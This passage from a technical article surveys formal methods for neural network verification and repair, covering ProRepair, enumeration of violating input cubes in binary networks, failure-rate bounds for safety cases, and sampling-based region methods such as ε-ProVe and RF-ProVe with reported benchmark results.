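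*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* presents a comparable method for ReLU networks, a common type of real-valued network that is linear within each of many small input regions. The method adds a patch network for the region containing the faulty input and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Changing the existing parameters is riskier. In the running example, raising the thresholds of h1 and h2 from 2 to 3 also removes all seven violations. But the changed network starts the machine on only seven of the 16 inputs with the guard closed, whereas the original starts it on 15.

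Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, try to limit such side effects in real-valued networks. Their program, ProRepair, works as follows:

1. It finds a few inputs that violate the property.
2. It computes a box of hidden-layer values from which the later layers produce the right output.
3. It adjusts the earlier layers so that the violating inputs lead to values inside this box.
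4. A verifier checks the whole input region. The program splits any part that fails and repairs it further.

ProRepair repaired all 36 networks that broke a safety property somewhere in a region, while the best earlier method repaired eight. That earlier method needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory for a single region with 16 inputs. In one test on a network with a planted trigger, the earlier method reduced accuracy by nearly 40 per cent, while ProRepair reduced it by 1.5 per cent.

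These methods can't be applied directly to a BNN, whose weights can't be adjusted by small amounts. Flipping one weight changes the neuron's count by one on every input. Developers would more likely retrain the network with examples from the listed cubes.

An unfinished list is enough for retraining, because even a complete list would no longer describe the retrained network. The list should still include different kinds of failure, since a biased one could leave whole groups of them untouched. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) restarts training from areas where the agent has broken a rule before, without using a verified list. After retraining, the old cubes are still good tests, because one solver query per cube shows whether the new network fails anywhere in that cube.

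### Finding a shared cause

Zhang and colleagues explain a network's errors with prime cubes and essential features. A prime cube is a sufficient condition for an error, and essential features are the literals that all inputs with that error share.

One prime cube is useful on its own, but finding the essential features, which are the input values that all failures share, requires knowing every failure. In the running example, when the list contains only the first cube, every listed failure has x1 = x2 = 1. In the complete list, all failures share only x3 = 0, which the precondition already required, so an engineer has to deal with the two causes separately.

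Prime cubes are better than disjoint ones for finding what causes a violation, because a disjoint cube can contain a literal that only prevents overlap with another cube, such as ¬x1 in (¬x3, ¬x1, x4, x5), and a reader can mistake that literal for a cause.

Zhang and colleagues computed both kinds of explanation for P12, which has 784 input pixels. When they let the 28 pixels in the top row of a 0 vary, the prime cube left all 28 free, so P12 recognises this 0 in all 268 million variants, however dirty the top row is. For the 1 that P12 can mistake for a 4, the prime cube gives a top-row pattern that always causes the error. Neither result applies to other images of the same digit, because the remaining 756 pixels keep their values from the original image.

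The essential features of the 8s that P12 mistakes for a 4 within four pixel changes, and of a similar set of 9s, have to be compared with the original image:

- If the pattern fixes a pixel to a changed value, every one of these errors depends on that change. Protecting this pixel prevents them all. There can be at most four such pixels, because no image in the region has more than four changes.
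- If the pattern fixes a pixel to its original value, none of these errors involves changing it.
- If the pattern leaves a pixel free, some of the errors change it and others don't. The pattern doesn't show which combinations of free pixels are dangerous.

Most pixels of a pattern may therefore be fixed only because changing them doesn't help turn this 8 into a 4. The fixed pixels don't show which parts of the digit P12 uses.

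### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Zhang and colleagues point out that safety standards for autonomous vehicles specify failure rates for some components, so finding one violation doesn't show whether a network meets them.

If the cubes are disjoint, one can add up their probabilities. Under the earlier assumptions about the sensors, the first cube alone shows that the machine starts with the guard open at least 0.25 per cent of the time. This is enough to reject the network if the limit is 0.1 per cent. If the limit is 0.5 per cent, the network passes, because the failure rate found earlier under these assumptions was 0.44 per cent, but the unfinished list can't show this.

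Listing harmless regions gives an upper limit on the failure rate. When the guard is open, the cube (¬x3, ¬x1, ¬x4) contains 4 of the 16 possible inputs, and none of them starts the machine. So at most 12 of the 16 can be failures, and the failure rate is at most 0.75 per cent. Each further cube in either list narrows the range between the lower and upper limits.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses this idea for continuous inputs. In one test, two regions were enough to prove, in less than a second, that a network gives the required output on at least 95.2 per cent of the inputs. In another, six regions were enough to prove this for 90.8 per cent of the inputs in 5.6 seconds.

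Such shares are useful in a safety case only if they reflect how often each input occurs. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) therefore allows inputs with unequal probabilities and gives confidence intervals for the volumes of the regions. It also handles convolutional networks, which earlier versions of the method could not. A user with a list of cubes, rather than only a count, can likewise recalculate the failure rate for new operating conditions without running the solver again.

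### Regions of continuous inputs

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks* calls the task of listing all safe regions AllDNN-Verification. The same definition works for unsafe regions. Marzari and colleagues show that the task is #P-hard and propose an approximate method, ε-ProVe:

1. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box.
2. If all of them are safe, it lists the box as safe. If all of them are violations, it lists the box as unsafe.
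3. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

If less than a share R of a box is safe, the chance that n random inputs from it are all safe is below R^n. With R = 99.5 per cent, finding 3,500 random inputs from each box all safe is enough to give 99.9 per cent confidence that every box in a list of 10,000 is at least 99.5 per cent safe.

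| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe share in the list | Reference value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 seconds |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 seconds |

The reference value for the small network comes from an exact count that took 234 minutes, and the other two come from a million random inputs. Over all the networks tested, ε-ProVe missed an average of 1.27 per cent of the safe area.

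The paper also proves a minimum coverage. If the safe area consists of boxes whose sides are at least k times the minimum side length, the list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. But the theorem requires the minimum box to fill more than a fraction 1 − R of the whole space. With R = 99.5 per cent and five or more inputs, k can be at most 2, so the guaranteed coverage is zero. The evidence for good coverage on the aircraft and robot networks therefore comes only from the experiment.

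The permitted error also matters when failures are rare. In the aircraft network, only about 0.75 per cent of inputs are violations. Boxes that cover 97.47 per cent of the space and are each 99.5 per cent safe could contain almost two thirds of these violations. The actual errors are probably much smaller. When Marzari and colleagues checked 252 boxes of another network with an exact method, 250 contained no violations and the other two were each less than 0.05 per cent unsafe.

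*Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability* (Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for BNNs with real-valued inputs. It represents a set of inputs as a star set, which consists of a centre, several directions and linear inequalities that limit how far the set extends in each direction. A linear layer turns one star set into another. If a neuron's sum can be both negative and non-negative within a set, the method splits the set at zero and fixes the neuron's output in each part. At the end, it keeps the parts that lead to an unsafe output and traces their inequalities back to the inputs, which gives a complete set of counterexamples.

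The resulting regions don't overlap, because each split puts its two parts on opposite sides of an inequality. They can also have slanted boundaries, so a single region can cover all failures in which three readings add up to at least 255, which would need 32,896 boxes. In a fully connected network, all splits happen at the first layer with binary outputs, since every later value is constant within each part. A layer of n neurons can still produce up to 2^n parts.

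The experiments covered fully connected digit classifiers with 220 to 1,220 neurons. On the largest, the exact method took three to five seconds per image, whereas Marabou, an established verifier, reached its 5,000-second limit on every image. The paper doesn't report how many regions were found. There were probably few, because the exact method was about as fast as an approximate version that never splits. On convolutional networks, the exact method ran out of time and memory. Jia and Rinard's solver, which rounds the inputs first, solved all the test cases on their own convolutional networks.

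### What giving up exactness buys

Marzari and colleagues compared their newer program, RF-ProVe, with PREMAP, ε-ProVe and an exact method. The regions in this comparison contain the inputs for which a network gives a chosen output, which need not be a failure. The two tasks were another aircraft collision avoidance system and an aerospace control task called Dubinsrejoin, both with a target coverage of 90 per cent.

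| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrong inputs in the regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
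| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

On the first task, most of the gain came from giving up full coverage. PREMAP was about 500 times faster than the exact method and needed far fewer regions, even though it proves every region correct. Allowing a few wrong inputs mattered more on the harder task, where only RF-ProVe reached the target.

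RF-ProVe trains many small decision trees on 20,000 random inputs and keeps the boxes in which all examples give the wanted output. It then samples each box until it has at least 1,379 examples, and drops the box if any of them gives a wrong output. Without this test, the share of inputs that give a wrong output on Dubinsrejoin rose from 0.3 to 3.4 per cent. The test gives 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the inputs in a box give a wrong output. This confidence applies to each box separately, so there could be a 13 per cent chance that at least one of 136 boxes exceeds the limit.

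For a BNN, sampling could speed up the enumeration without making the list less reliable. A program could use random inputs to decide which literals to drop from a violating input, then call the solver once to prove that the resulting cube contains only violations. For a 784-pixel image, this takes one solver call instead of up to 784 if the proof succeeds. The solver would still be needed to find new violations, because random inputs seldom reveal rare ones.
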